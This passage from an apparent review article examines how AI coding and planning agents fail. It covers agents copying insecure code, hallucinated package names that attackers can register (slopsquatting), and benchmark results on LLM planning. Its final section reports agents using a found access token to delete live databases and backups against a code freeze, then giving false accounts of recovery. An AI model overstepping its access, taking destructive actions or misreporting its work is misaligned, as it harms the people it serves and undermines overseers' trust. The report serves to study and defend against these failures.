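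The agents copied fairly specific flaws. Neighbours whose flaws could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference to their code. This counts against the idea that insecure surroundings simply lower the quality of everything an agent writes.

The size of the effect depended on the prompt. Telling the agent to follow the project's structure and style, as the lender's programmers might well do, widened the gap in the C and C++ projects from 25–49 points to 39–55. In the web applications, GLM 5.3's loss when the surrounding code was insecure doubled to 9 points. Warning the agent not to bring in bugs from existing code, or giving it a general security reminder, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points in the C and C++ projects. With the general reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw every time when the surrounding code was secure, but only 68% of the time when it was insecure.

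In the web applications, agents also benefited less from secure neighbouring code when they were warned about existing bugs than when they were told to follow the existing style. The warning seems to make agents rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good patterns from bad.

Sun and colleagues argue that the damage could accumulate, because each copied flaw becomes an example for later code. They tested only one round of additions, but found that five pieces of insecure code nearby did more harm than one.

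### Recognising a flaw and avoiding it

Sun and colleagues then returned to flawed C and C++ code that GLM 5.3, Opus 5.5 and Astra had written in insecure surroundings. They continued each conversation in two separate copies, asking the agent in one whether its code contained any bugs and in the other why it had written the code that way. When asked about bugs, the agents named the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, from 64.2% for Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for Astra. But on finishing the original task, Opus 5.5 had warned the user about the flaw in only 11.8% of cases, and the other two had never done so.

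Writing and reviewing code can be treated as two different samples from the same network, which helps explain why a model can write code whose flaws it can recognise. Let c be the task and the files the agent has read, y the code, q the request for a review and v the verdict. Writing draws y from P(y | c), and reviewing draws v from P(v | c, y, q). A model can assign a high probability to flawed code given c, and also to the verdict "the length check is missing" given c, that code and q. A similar function without a check in the files makes the model more likely to write another without one, whereas a question about bugs makes it more likely to list bugs. Ordinary generation doesn't include a review unless the model happens to produce one.

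A reviewer also sees the whole program. Livshits points out that no one can call half-written code insecure because it has not yet sanitised a user's input, since it may still do so further down. But Sun and colleagues' agents could reason, run their code and revise it before they finished, so writing without the whole program in view is only part of the explanation.

These findings are strong evidence against ignorance as the main cause, as is an experiment by Xu and colleagues with four open-weight models on CyberNative. When the prompt contained only the names and catalogue numbers of the likely weaknesses, 88.0% of programs were safe by their measure, close to the 91.2% with full advice. With randomly chosen weaknesses, 44.2% were safe. A name doesn't explain how to avoid a flaw, so the models must have already learned how, but they usually failed to apply that knowledge to the task without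 a cue.

Ignorance may still explain some of the roughly 30% of flaws that the agents did not name. The 69.9% may also overstate how well the agents recognise flaws, because Sun and colleagues asked only about flawed code and did not measure false alarms. When Le and colleagues had GPT-5.2, an older model, judge source code, it flagged 72% of the insecure programs but also 50% of the secure ones. Naming the exact flaw is harder than judging whether code is secure, but an agent that lists enough possible bugs will sometimes include the right one.

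When asked why they had written the code that way, the agents cited similar flawed code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of cases. These explanations may be unreliable, but the case for imitation doesn't depend on them, because changing the surrounding code changed the results.

Sun and colleagues suggest adding a review after the code is written, but Le and colleagues' results indicate that this may not be enough. They had GPT-5.4 mini revise its CWEval programs over five rounds, with feedback from one of four sources. For each source, the table shows how much the share of secure programs rose according to that source, and how much the share of programs that were both working and secure changed on hidden tests.

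| Source of feedback | Gain by its own verdict, in points | Change on hidden tests, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LLM that reads the code | 16.0 | 0 |
| LLM that writes security tests | 11.8 | −1.7 |
| CodeQL | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| FALCON | 33.3 | 25.2 |

Le and colleagues' own system, FALCON, has an LLM write scripts that attack the program, then records what happens when they run. It applies fixed rules to detect signs of a successful attack, and an LLM judges the cases the rules don't settle. Judging what a program did on one input is easier than judging everything it might do. GPT-5.2 judged 88% of recorded runs correctly, but was right only 61% of the time from source code. In the large projects of SusVibes, however, FALCON raised the share of tasks that met the security criterion by only three to five percentage points. It can report a flaw only if one of its attacks triggers it.

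## Why do models call on packages that do not exist?

The flaws described so far are in code that the model writes itself. Most programs also use packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published. A project lists the packages it needs in a file called a manifest, and a package manager downloads them from a registry, a public collection in which every package has its own name. PyPI is the main registry for Python, and npm is the main one for JavaScript. If the lender's script has to read risk scores from a spreadsheet, the agent will probably run `pip install` with the name of a package that reads spreadsheets instead of writing that code itself.

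A model samples a package's name the same way it samples any other text. If the registry has no package by that name, the name is a package hallucination. Trying to install it fails with an error, which is a nuisance but harmless.

An invented package name becomes dangerous when an attacker registers it. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads (Churilov, 2026, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*). An attacker who finds out which names a model tends to invent can publish harmful code under one of them. If a model then invents that name, the installation succeeds and the user runs the attacker's code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting, after "AI slop" and typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelt versions of popular names. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the word in 2025, according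 to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026).

A package can run code during installation, yet no mainstream package manager treats installing as a security-sensitive step, according to *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026). At the lender, the attacker's code would run with the agent's access, including the password for the live database.

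### The 2024 baseline

For *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and the rest were programming tasks that an LLM wrote from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected the install commands in each answer, then asked the model which packages its code needed and which would help with the task. They checked all the names against the Python and JavaScript package registries as of January 2024.

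The commercial models, three versions of GPT, invented 5.2% of the packages they referred to, and the open models invented 21.7%. Together the models produced 205,474 different names of packages that did not exist.

### The same prompts in 2026

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected one answer per prompt from each, for a total of 199,840. The table shows the results from the corrected version of November 2026.

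| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Generations with an invented package | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per generation. Both it and Haiku received 39,969 prompts. By Churilov's figures, Haiku's answers contain about 30,200 package references, 1,098 of them invented, and GPT-5.4-mini's contain about 19,600, 982 of them invented. GPT-5.4-mini made fewer invented references, but they were a larger share of its total.

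Refusals explain much of the difference. A refusal mentions no packages, so it doesn't count toward the rate per mention. In the rate per generation, it counts as an answer without an invented package, so refusals lower that rate. Without them, GPT-5.4-mini's rate per generation rises from 2.15% to about 3.1%, while Haiku's rises only from 2.34% to about 2.4%. GPT-5.4-mini then ranks third of the five. Churilov also counts an empty reply or "none" as a refusal, so some refusals may be sensible replies to questions that needed no code. Refusals can also distort the rate per mention if a model tends to decline the prompts on which it would have invented the most packages.

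Someone deciding whether to trust a particular package name needs the hallucination rate per mention. The rate per generation is more useful for estimating how many of a day's requests will produce an invented package.

Commercial models seem to have improved since 2024 in JavaScript but not in Python. In JavaScript, the 2026 models invented 1.7–2.9% of the packages they mentioned, down from 4.0–8.7% for the GPT models of 2024. In Python, the rate was 4.4–6.0%, compared with 3.6–5.8% in 2024. Churilov concludes that the 2026 models are level with the best commercial models of 2024, whose lowest rate was GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but that figure is for Python only. The comparison between years is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking for lists of packages, while Churilov took them from the install commands and import statements in the answers.

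DeepSeek V3.2, the only one of the five models with downloadable weights, did about as well as the commercial ones. Small open models do worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured an average package hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some very small.

### What the live registry checks changed

Earlier versions of Churilov's study reported hallucination rates of 4.6–6.1% per package mention. They used package lists from 2025, so they counted real packages as invented if those packages were published after the lists but before the experiment.

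A second error came from confusing a package's registered name with the name code uses to load it. In Python, `import yaml` loads a package registered as PyYAML. The earlier versions treated many such import names as package names, so they counted correct code as hallucination.

For the November version, Churilov first removed known import names and strings that no registry would accept as a name. Software then looked up the remaining names in the live registries by two methods, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. A name counted as missing only if every lookup agreed. If the package existed, the software compared its creation date with the time of the model's answer.

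The rates fell by about a fifth for every model. Of the 1,394 mentions by Haiku that had counted as invented, the new checks removed 296 and left 1,098. The 296 break down as follows:

- 189 came from correct import statements;
- 51 named packages published before Haiku answered;
- 44 broke the registries' naming rules;
- 11 remained unclear;
- 1 was a variant spelling of a real package.

The list of names that all five models invented shrank from the 127 reported earlier to 104.

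The software probably still miscounts some hallucinations. The table of known import names has only about 1,157 entries, so rarer mismatches still count as hallucinations. The software can also undercount, because it reads only two kinds of install command and misses packages that a project lists elsewhere. Similar choices affect the results of other studies. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* would have reported 32.3% instead of 24.7% if it had counted modules that come with the language as missing packages.

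### Where the names come from

Package names tend to combine familiar parts, such as a file format, a task and a prefix like "py". A model trained on thousands of these names can give a high probability to one that fits the pattern but nobody has registered. The risk is greatest where the training text rarely mentions the real package.

Random sampling is only part of the cause. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, always choosing the most probable token lowered the hallucination rate for Python from 24.7% to 19.3%, so most of the errors remained without random sampling.

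Spracklen and colleagues also looked for simpler explanations. Deleted packages accounted for only 0.17% of the invented Python names. Misspellings don't explain much either, since only 13.4% of the names were within two characters of a real one and nearly half differed by six or more. Another 8.7% matched real JavaScript packages, so the models had sometimes confused the two languages.

The topic of a request strongly affects how often models invent packages. Hillah and colleagues gave six models 189 ordinary programming tasks and found almost no invented packages. Hallucinations appeared with a second set of 100 prompts about obscure or nonexistent libraries. When the prompt itself names a nonexistent library, *Importing Phantoms* (2025) calls the resulting error an induced hallucination. It calls the error natural when the model supplies the name unasked. Churilov found a smaller difference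 between topics, with invented packages making up 2–3% of mentions for the Stack Overflow questions and about 5% for the tasks based on package descriptions, which are often more specialised. In code from real chat logs, *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found that names appearing in hundreds of programs were never invented, and that newer models' errors were mostly one-offs.

The 104 names that all five models invented need a different explanation, since four companies built these models. Churilov suggests that tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and that models from different companies learn the same mistake from the same web pages. The models may also extend a naming convention too far. Neither idea has been tested, but about half of the 104 names differ by one character from the name of a registered package, which is consistent with both.

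### What single answers leave out

In Churilov's experiment, neither Claude model used extended thinking, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning. More reasoning might lower the hallucination rates. The prompts have also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the rates look too low. None of the five models was its developer's strongest by November.

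More importantly, each model gave one answer and never found out whether its packages would install, whereas an agent usually does find out. If the lender's agent invents a name, the package manager reports an error, and the agent can search for the right one. Current agents often check packages before using them. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave coding agents tasks built around popular packages. In Java projects, Claude Opus 5.5 looked up the available versions in the registry before writing the manifest in 24 of 30 runs, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 14.

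An agent's rate of lasting package hallucinations is therefore probably lower than Churilov's figures. But the error message only appears while the name is unregistered. Once an attacker has registered that name, the installation succeeds and the agent has no reason to try another, so the dangerous hallucinations go uncorrected. An agent can also invent a stand-in for a missing package instead of reporting the problem, a behaviour that *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) investigates.

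### Defences that look names up

A program can use a single lookup to check whether a package exists, which is possible for few other questions about generated code. Sharma and colleagues' tool, YUL, runs this check inside the agent loop. When the agent tries to write a manifest or run an install command for a specific version, YUL checks each package against the registry. If one doesn't exist, it blocks the action and tells the agent to use a real package. In one test, the researchers told Claude Code to add a nonexistent package without looking it up. The agent tried to add it, and YUL blocked the change.

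The check works equally well for a model that hallucinates often, because it does not rely on the model's judgement. However, it has to find the package names, and some Python projects assemble their list of packages with ordinary program code, which YUL cannot read without running it.

*PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names earlier, while the model is still generating them. Another approach is to search a database for suitable packages and add the results to the prompt. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, this lowered the average hallucination rate for Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, but the model can still generate names that are not in the results.

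Asking a model to check its own package names helps only a little. Three of the four models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could tell real names from their own invented ones more than 75% of the time. But when two open models reviewed their packages and tried again, the share of recommended packages that didn't exist fell only from 16.1% to 13.0% for one and from 26.3% to 25.5% for the other. Further training on valid answers cut the first model's share to 2.7%, but the proportion of programming problems it solved at the first attempt fell from 51% to 25%.

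### Why existence does not prove safety

A registry check confirms that a package exists, but the lender needs to know that it is safe to run. In slopsquatting, an attacker exploits this gap by publishing a malicious package under a name that models hallucinate. As Spracklen and colleagues point out in a later article, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), the attacker can also add fake documentation and a code repository that imitates a real one, which may mislead even a careful programmer.

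Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov's models produced, people had registered only 25, or roughly 1%, within about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers or defenders may have registered some of them to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages, which the registries have since removed.

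Churilov could test whether publishing the names attracts attackers because the list of names that all five models invented was online by mistake from 30 April 2026 until November. In that time, strangers registered 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones, about 1% of each. In a stricter comparison of similar names, they registered 0 of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. Publication had no detectable effect, but a study of this size could reliably detect only a rise from 1% to about 10%. Few people may have noticed the list, since its archived copy had only 20 downloads, so deliberate publicity could have a different result.

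In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) argue that registered names are already half of the problem. Their detector flagged 179 packages in answers from small open models, and half of these existed on PyPI. But it flagged the existing packages because of signs such as few listed maintainers, and nobody showed that they were harmful. One name, which correct code uses to import a well-known image library, accounts for 36 of these 90 flags. Many of the flags may therefore be false alarms like those Churilov had to remove.

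Signs of this sort are weak evidence at best, because honest programmers publish new packages every day. Hillah and colleagues treat a new package with no named author as suspicious, but they give it only a 30% probability of having a hallucinated or attacker-registered name, and that number is an engineering judgement.

An approved list gives better protection because it requires that someone has vetted a package, not just that the package exists. A company can keep vetted packages in an internal registry and let its agents install nothing else, though this is only as good as the vetting. A lock file protects only the packages that a project already uses. It records the exact version of each one, often with a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents, so the package manager can refuse anything that has changed. If the lender's agent is allowed to add a new package and update the lock file,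 the file will record the attacker's package as well.

All of these checks also depend on the agent downloading from the expected source. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* found that coding agents were far better at catching suspicious names than suspicious sources, and installed from untrusted registries almost unconditionally.

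## Can a language model produce plans that satisfy every constraint?

A single registry lookup can show whether a package exists, but a step in a plan can't be checked on its own, because whether an agent can take it depends on what the earlier steps have changed. A plan can therefore consist entirely of real actions on real objects and still be impossible to carry out.

### A delivery plan and its validator

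Planning researchers define a task by a set of possible states S, a set of actions A, a function γ that gives the state after an action, a starting state s₀ and a set of goal states G. An action is applicable in a state if its preconditions hold there, and otherwise γ gives no next state. A plan is a sequence of actions a₁ to aₙ, and each step produces a new state:

sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) distinguishes executable plans from valid ones. A plan is executable if every action can be applied when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in a goal state.

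Suppose a truck and a parcel are in Paris, a road leads to London, and the goal is to have the parcel in London. The truck can drive, load and unload. In PDDL, the planning language described earlier, loading looks like this, with question marks before the variables:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p - package ?t - truck ?c - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?c) (at ?t ?c))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?c))))
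```

A model proposes three steps:

```
1 (drive truck1 paris london)
2 (load parcel1 truck1 london)
3 (unload parcel1 truck1 london)
```

VAL, the validator used at the International Planning Competition, checks the plan step by step from the starting state. Step 1 passes because the truck is in Paris and the road exists. Step 2 requires the truck and the parcel to be in London, but the parcel is still in Paris. VAL rejects the plan and reports step 2 as the first failure, with the unmet precondition `(at parcel1 london)`. Loading the parcel in Paris before driving would fix the plan.

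If the truck loads the parcel, drives to London and stops, every step is applicable, so the plan is executable. It is still invalid because the parcel never leaves the truck, and VAL rejects it too.

### The case that LLMs cannot plan

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a benchmark that tests LLMs on planning in small formal worlds. The best known is Blocksworld, where a hand moves one block at a time to build the required stacks. Its tasks have at most five blocks, and each can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Models of the time wrote plans that looked plausible but often failed validation.

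LLMs did even worse when the researchers obfuscated the task by replacing the names of actions and objects. If "stack a b" becomes "qex k7 m2" throughout, the preconditions and effects stay the same, and every solution to the old task translates into a solution to the new one. A classical planner, a search program that ignores what names mean, does equally well on both. A model that followed the preconditions should have coped too, so the drop in performance suggested that LLMs were relying on familiar wording.

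In 2024, Kambhampati and colleagues argued from this evidence that LLMs cannot plan by themselves but can propose plans to a sound external checker, a design called LLM-Modulo. In the earlier experiments that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues review, plans got worse when the model critiqued its own work and improved when sound external verifiers checked them. The first reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in 2024, did much better on PlanBench but remained unreliable on larger and obfuscated tasks.

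### Newer models on 360 new tasks

The negative half of that position no longer holds for the best models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, updated 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include Blocksworld, delivery by truck, an elevator that serves waiting passengers, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Some Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks and need more than 1,000 steps.

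Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task on one processor core. VAL checked every plan the models produced. The researchers then repeated the test with every name replaced by a random string.

| Planner or model | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
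|---|---|---|
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's narrow lead over the planner Scorpion Maidu depends on the mix of domains. Gemini solved more tasks in four of the eight domains and fewer in the other four. In Childsnack, which is about making sandwiches for children with allergies, it solved 44 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 23. Without that domain, Scorpion Maidu would lead 211 to 201. In Rovers, where several vehicles collect samples and send back data, Gemini solved 16 and Scorpion Maidu 31. The models did best in domains where the same pattern of actions repeats.

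The scores with random names are harder to attribute to recall. In four of the eight domains, Gemini's reasoning text shows that it often recognised the disguised domain from its structure, so it may have recalled a strategy for it. In the other four, Gemini never identified the domain and still lost only seven of the 141 tasks it had solved with normal names.

Other models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually renamed the predicates, the terms that describe a Blocksworld state. The share of one LLM's plans that were valid fell from 67.5% with the normal names to 40.0% with all of them replaced.

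### What a failure looks like

An LLM can return a complete plan in the right format with one impossible step in the middle, whereas a classical planner that fails runs out of time or memory and returns nothing. Corrêa and colleagues therefore checked every plan with the validator VAL and discarded the ones it rejected.

The figure of 245 therefore describes a model paired with a validator. Without the validator, the same run would have given the user 245 correct plans and up to 115 wrong ones, with no way to tell from the output which were correct. Scorpion Maidu failed on more tasks, but its user would have known about every failure. The new results therefore don't undermine the other half of Kambhampati's position, that anyone who needs a correct plan should run the model's proposal through a sound checker. Such checkers have limits too, as do designs that leave the search to a solver.

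The result also applies only to tasks where experts had written down all the rules in PDDL and any valid plan counted, however long. Finding the shortest plan is much harder, and classical planners are still decisively better at it. The baseline planners also need far less computing power. They typically finish in seconds on one core, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory.

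### Lower scores in other tests

Some tests of equally new models give much lower scores on shorter tasks. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025), which includes new experiments from June to September 2026, used tasks whose shortest solutions average about nine actions. Among the plans that could be evaluated, 54% of Claude Opus 4.8's were valid, compared with 52% of GPT 6 Sol's and 46% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

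The way the task is written explains part of the difference. Across the eight models Armony and colleagues tested, 58% of plans were valid when the prompt gave the task in PDDL with one example, and 16% when it described the task in ordinary language with no example. Corrêa and colleagues used only PDDL. Armony and colleagues also discarded 5,479 of 16,000 attempts because the model produced nothing, timed out or wrote something their software couldn't read as a plan, so the remaining plans may not be typical.

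The conclusion that LLMs show no clear evidence of keeping track of the state is too strong for some of the newest models. In a satellite-scheduling domain, 97% of GPT 6 Sol's plans were executable, which is hard to achieve without tracking the state in some form. But only 39% were valid, so most of the failures were plans that obeyed every precondition but didn't reach the goal.

A model can make only legal moves and still fail to reach the goal. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested four models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame. Even when an external program gave the models only legal moves to choose from, they solved none of the puzzles, because they looped or chose moves that brought them no closer to the solution.

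Settings can matter as much as the model. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two recent models on parts of PlanBench and on Natural Plan, Google's set of scheduling and travel tasks. The table shows their success rates without an outside solver.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| PlanBench, moving crates between depots | 21% | 99% |
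| PlanBench, logistics | 49% | 97% |
| PlanBench, obfuscated Blocksworld | 33% | 97% |
| PlanBench, obfuscated logistics | 7% | 98% |
| Natural Plan, finding a meeting slot | 83% | 93% |
| Natural Plan, meeting friends across a city | 85% | 84% |
| Natural Plan, multi-city trips | 5% | 98% |

The PlanBench rows alone don't settle whether LLMs can plan. GPT-5.4 averages 28% on them, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averages 77%. A difference in how much the models reasoned before answering would explain this gap better than a loss of ability between generations.

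GPT-5.4's 5% score on the trip tasks is also suspect. The official solutions count a day of travel as a day spent in both cities, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only for the city of departure, so a sensible itinerary can be marked wrong. Some of the meeting tasks have several correct slots but only one in the answer key. An LLM scored each plan by comparing it with the key, and when it scored the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the success rate on a task varied by up to 12 points.

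### Many requirements at once

The lender's rollout is closer to an office task than to Blocksworld. *PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 467 such tasks, covering more than 30 types of work such as staff rotas, hiring and power supply. Each prompt contains all the information needed, and an LLM judges the plan against a checklist of that task's requirements.

| Model | Single checks passed | Plans that passed every check |
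|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | 92.35% | 63.17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.36% | 53.25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 80.21% | 37.13% |

The gap between the columns matters most to a user, because one broken requirement, such as a single shift limit in a rota, can make the whole plan useless. On tasks with 15 or more checks, GPT-5.4 passed every check 40% of the time and Gemini 20%.

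In 65.5% of GPT-5.4's failed plans, the primary error was a wrong calculation or assignment, such as a shift given to someone who wasn't available. In 15.1% it was an omitted requirement, and in 11.3% it was a failure to track a changing situation. Repeating the rules in the prompt would therefore address only a minority of the failures.

These scores may understate the models' ability because the judge is an LLM, and an older one than most of those it grades. If it wrongly failed 2% of single checks, a flawless planner would pass all of six checks only 89% of the time. Professional annotators who reviewed a batch of the tasks also had to correct the source of about one in seven before keeping it. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4.

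Training on tasks with checkable answers helps. Zhao and colleagues used 300 such tasks to train a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. On TravelPlanner, an older trip-planning benchmark, the share of the model's plans that met every requirement rose from 29% to 47%.

### When no valid plan exists

If only one employee at the lender is allowed to approve cuts, the rule cannot be satisfied, and the correct answer is that no plan exists. A complete classical planner can establish this in a small task by searching every reachable state, but an LLM has to recognise it some other way.

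Older models rarely noticed when no plan could satisfy every constraint. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made solvable tasks impossible with small changes, such as removing the only truck in the destination city. They tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with various prompts and agent designs. The models noticed that a task was impossible in 32 of 360 attempts, or 8.9%. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 attempts. The researchers chose models without built-in reasoning, so newer models may do better. We can't tell from Corrêa and colleagues' scores, because their benchmark gives credit only for a valid plan.

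Some evidence suggests that judging what is possible at all is a separate skill from following the rules step by step. ACPBench-Hard splits planning into eight kinds of question, with 130 examples of each. Some concern a single step or state, such as which actions are applicable now. Others concern the whole space of possible plans, such as whether a given fact can ever become true, or which facts are landmarks, meaning that they must hold at some point in every valid plan. In the delivery example, "the parcel is in the truck" is a landmark.

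Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, fitted several statistical models to the answers of small open LLMs on this benchmark. The best fit with the fewest assumptions used two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, and two difficulties for each question, b₁ and b₂:

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂)

σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, a high value in one cannot make up for a low value in the other. An LLM with a 95% chance on the first factor and 20% on the second answers correctly only 19% of the time.

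Larger models and longer reasoning improved the first ability, which matters most for questions about single steps, but barely changed the second, which matters most for reachability and landmarks. The largest of these LLMs had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1's 671 billion, so the second ability's lack of improvement may not extend to the models that rival classical planners.

### Does every extra step lower the odds?

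By Qi and colleagues' arithmetic, even a small risk at each step makes a long plan likely to fail. The arithmetic doesn't require the steps to be independent. Let Cᵢ mean that step i is correct. The probability that all n steps are correct is

P(C₁) × P(C₂ | C₁) × … × P(Cₙ | C₁, …, Cₙ₋₁)

If a model always has the same chance p of getting the next step right, given no mistakes so far, every factor equals p and the product over n steps is pⁿ. The table shows pⁿ for 16 steps (the most that any Blocksworld problem in PlanBench requires), 200 steps and 1,729 steps.

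| Reliability per step | 16 steps | 200 steps | 1,729 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 13% | 0.000003% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 82% | 18% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 98% | 84% |

The last column comes from a valid 1,729-step plan that GPT-5 produced on its only attempt at one of Corrêa and colleagues' elevator tasks. If each step had a 99% chance of being correct, the chance of producing a valid plan that long would be about 1 in 35 million. The models also produced several other valid plans of more than 200 steps, which makes it less likely that this success was a lucky pick from hundreds of tasks. For plans like these, p must be much closer to 1 than 0.99 is.

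Plans also don't fail at a constant rate p per step. In Armony and colleagues' experiments, the first action was impossible in 39% of all plans, yet about a third of the plans were valid. If every step carried a 39% risk, only about 1% of nine-step plans would be free of errors. Averaging over strong and weak models explains some of the gap. Errors also depend on whether a model applies the rules correctly. A model that applies the elevator's rules correctly can repeat the same few actions hundreds of times without a mistake, while one that gets a precondition wrong will fail wherever that precondition matters.

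The same arithmetic applies to requirements as well as steps. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 92.35% chance of passing each check on PlanningBench, it would pass every check in a 15-check task about 30% of the time. It actually passed every check in 40% of tasks with 15 or more, so failures seem to cluster here too, although the success rate still falls as requirements accumulate.

Correction changes the calculation further. Suppose an agent notices and repairs a share r of its errors before they do any damage. Its reliability per step rises from p to

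p + (1 − p) × r

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs 90% of its errors, each step ends up correct 99.9% of the time, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. A reasoning model can make such repairs before it writes down the plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its full allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on a disguised task, and VAL checked only the final draft of the plan.

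Agents that act as they go can also check the current state between steps, which ought to raise r, but all four models tested by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues did worse as agents than when they planned everything in advance. GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks with its best prompt for planning in advance, and 40.0% as an agent. The researchers proved that an agent need never do worse in their test environment, because it can request the full task description, work out a whole plan internally and carry it out step by step within the limit on calls. The agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second call to the same model as a critic didn't raise any model's success rate.

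Those results show that older agents seldom checked before acting. They don't show how well agents recover, because the first impossible action ended the attempt. Many real environments let an agent continue after an error. An agent that drives the empty truck to London gets an error when it tries to load the parcel, and it can drive back to Paris and start again, having wasted a trip. But repair depends on such a signal. If the lender's live database accepts a cut with only one approval, the agent sees that the command succeeded, so r is close to zero for that kind of mistake.

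## Why do agents break stated rules while carrying out a task?

Suppose the lender's agent cuts three hundred credit limits with one approval each, although its prompt requires approvals from two employees. The record of its actions doesn't show why. The agent may have misread the tickets and counted two approvals on each. The software may have dropped the rule when it condensed a long history. Or the prompt may have contained both the rule and the correct number of approvals, and the model issued the commands anyway because the employee had asked it to finish the rollout.

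Only the misreading is strictly a hallucination, because it is the only case in which the agent relies on something false. An agent that gets every fact right can still break a rule because the sentence stating it was deleted, or because the model read the rule and didn't follow it. Clearer ticket data would prevent the misreading, but not the other two failures.

### False assumptions about the system

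In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to a timeline by Botcrawl, the agent's credentials didn't match, so it searched the code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live data and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

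The agent reportedly said afterwards that it had guessed and had not verified the volume. That statement is a sampled output, so it proves little. But deleting the volume would have been a harmless repair only if it held nothing except staging data, and it held other data.

The cause is harder to assign in the best-known case, from July 2025. Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's coding agent and had declared a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database anyway, with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had panicked after database queries came back empty. The empty results may have led it to assume that the database held nothing worth keeping. But the freeze applied whatever the database contained, so the agent may also have overridden the rule or lost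 track of it.

The agent's later statements are clearer examples of false output. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he then recovered the data himself. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, describes a rollback that also reverses database changes. Lemkin also accused the agent of fabricating reports and user data, according to SFist (2025).

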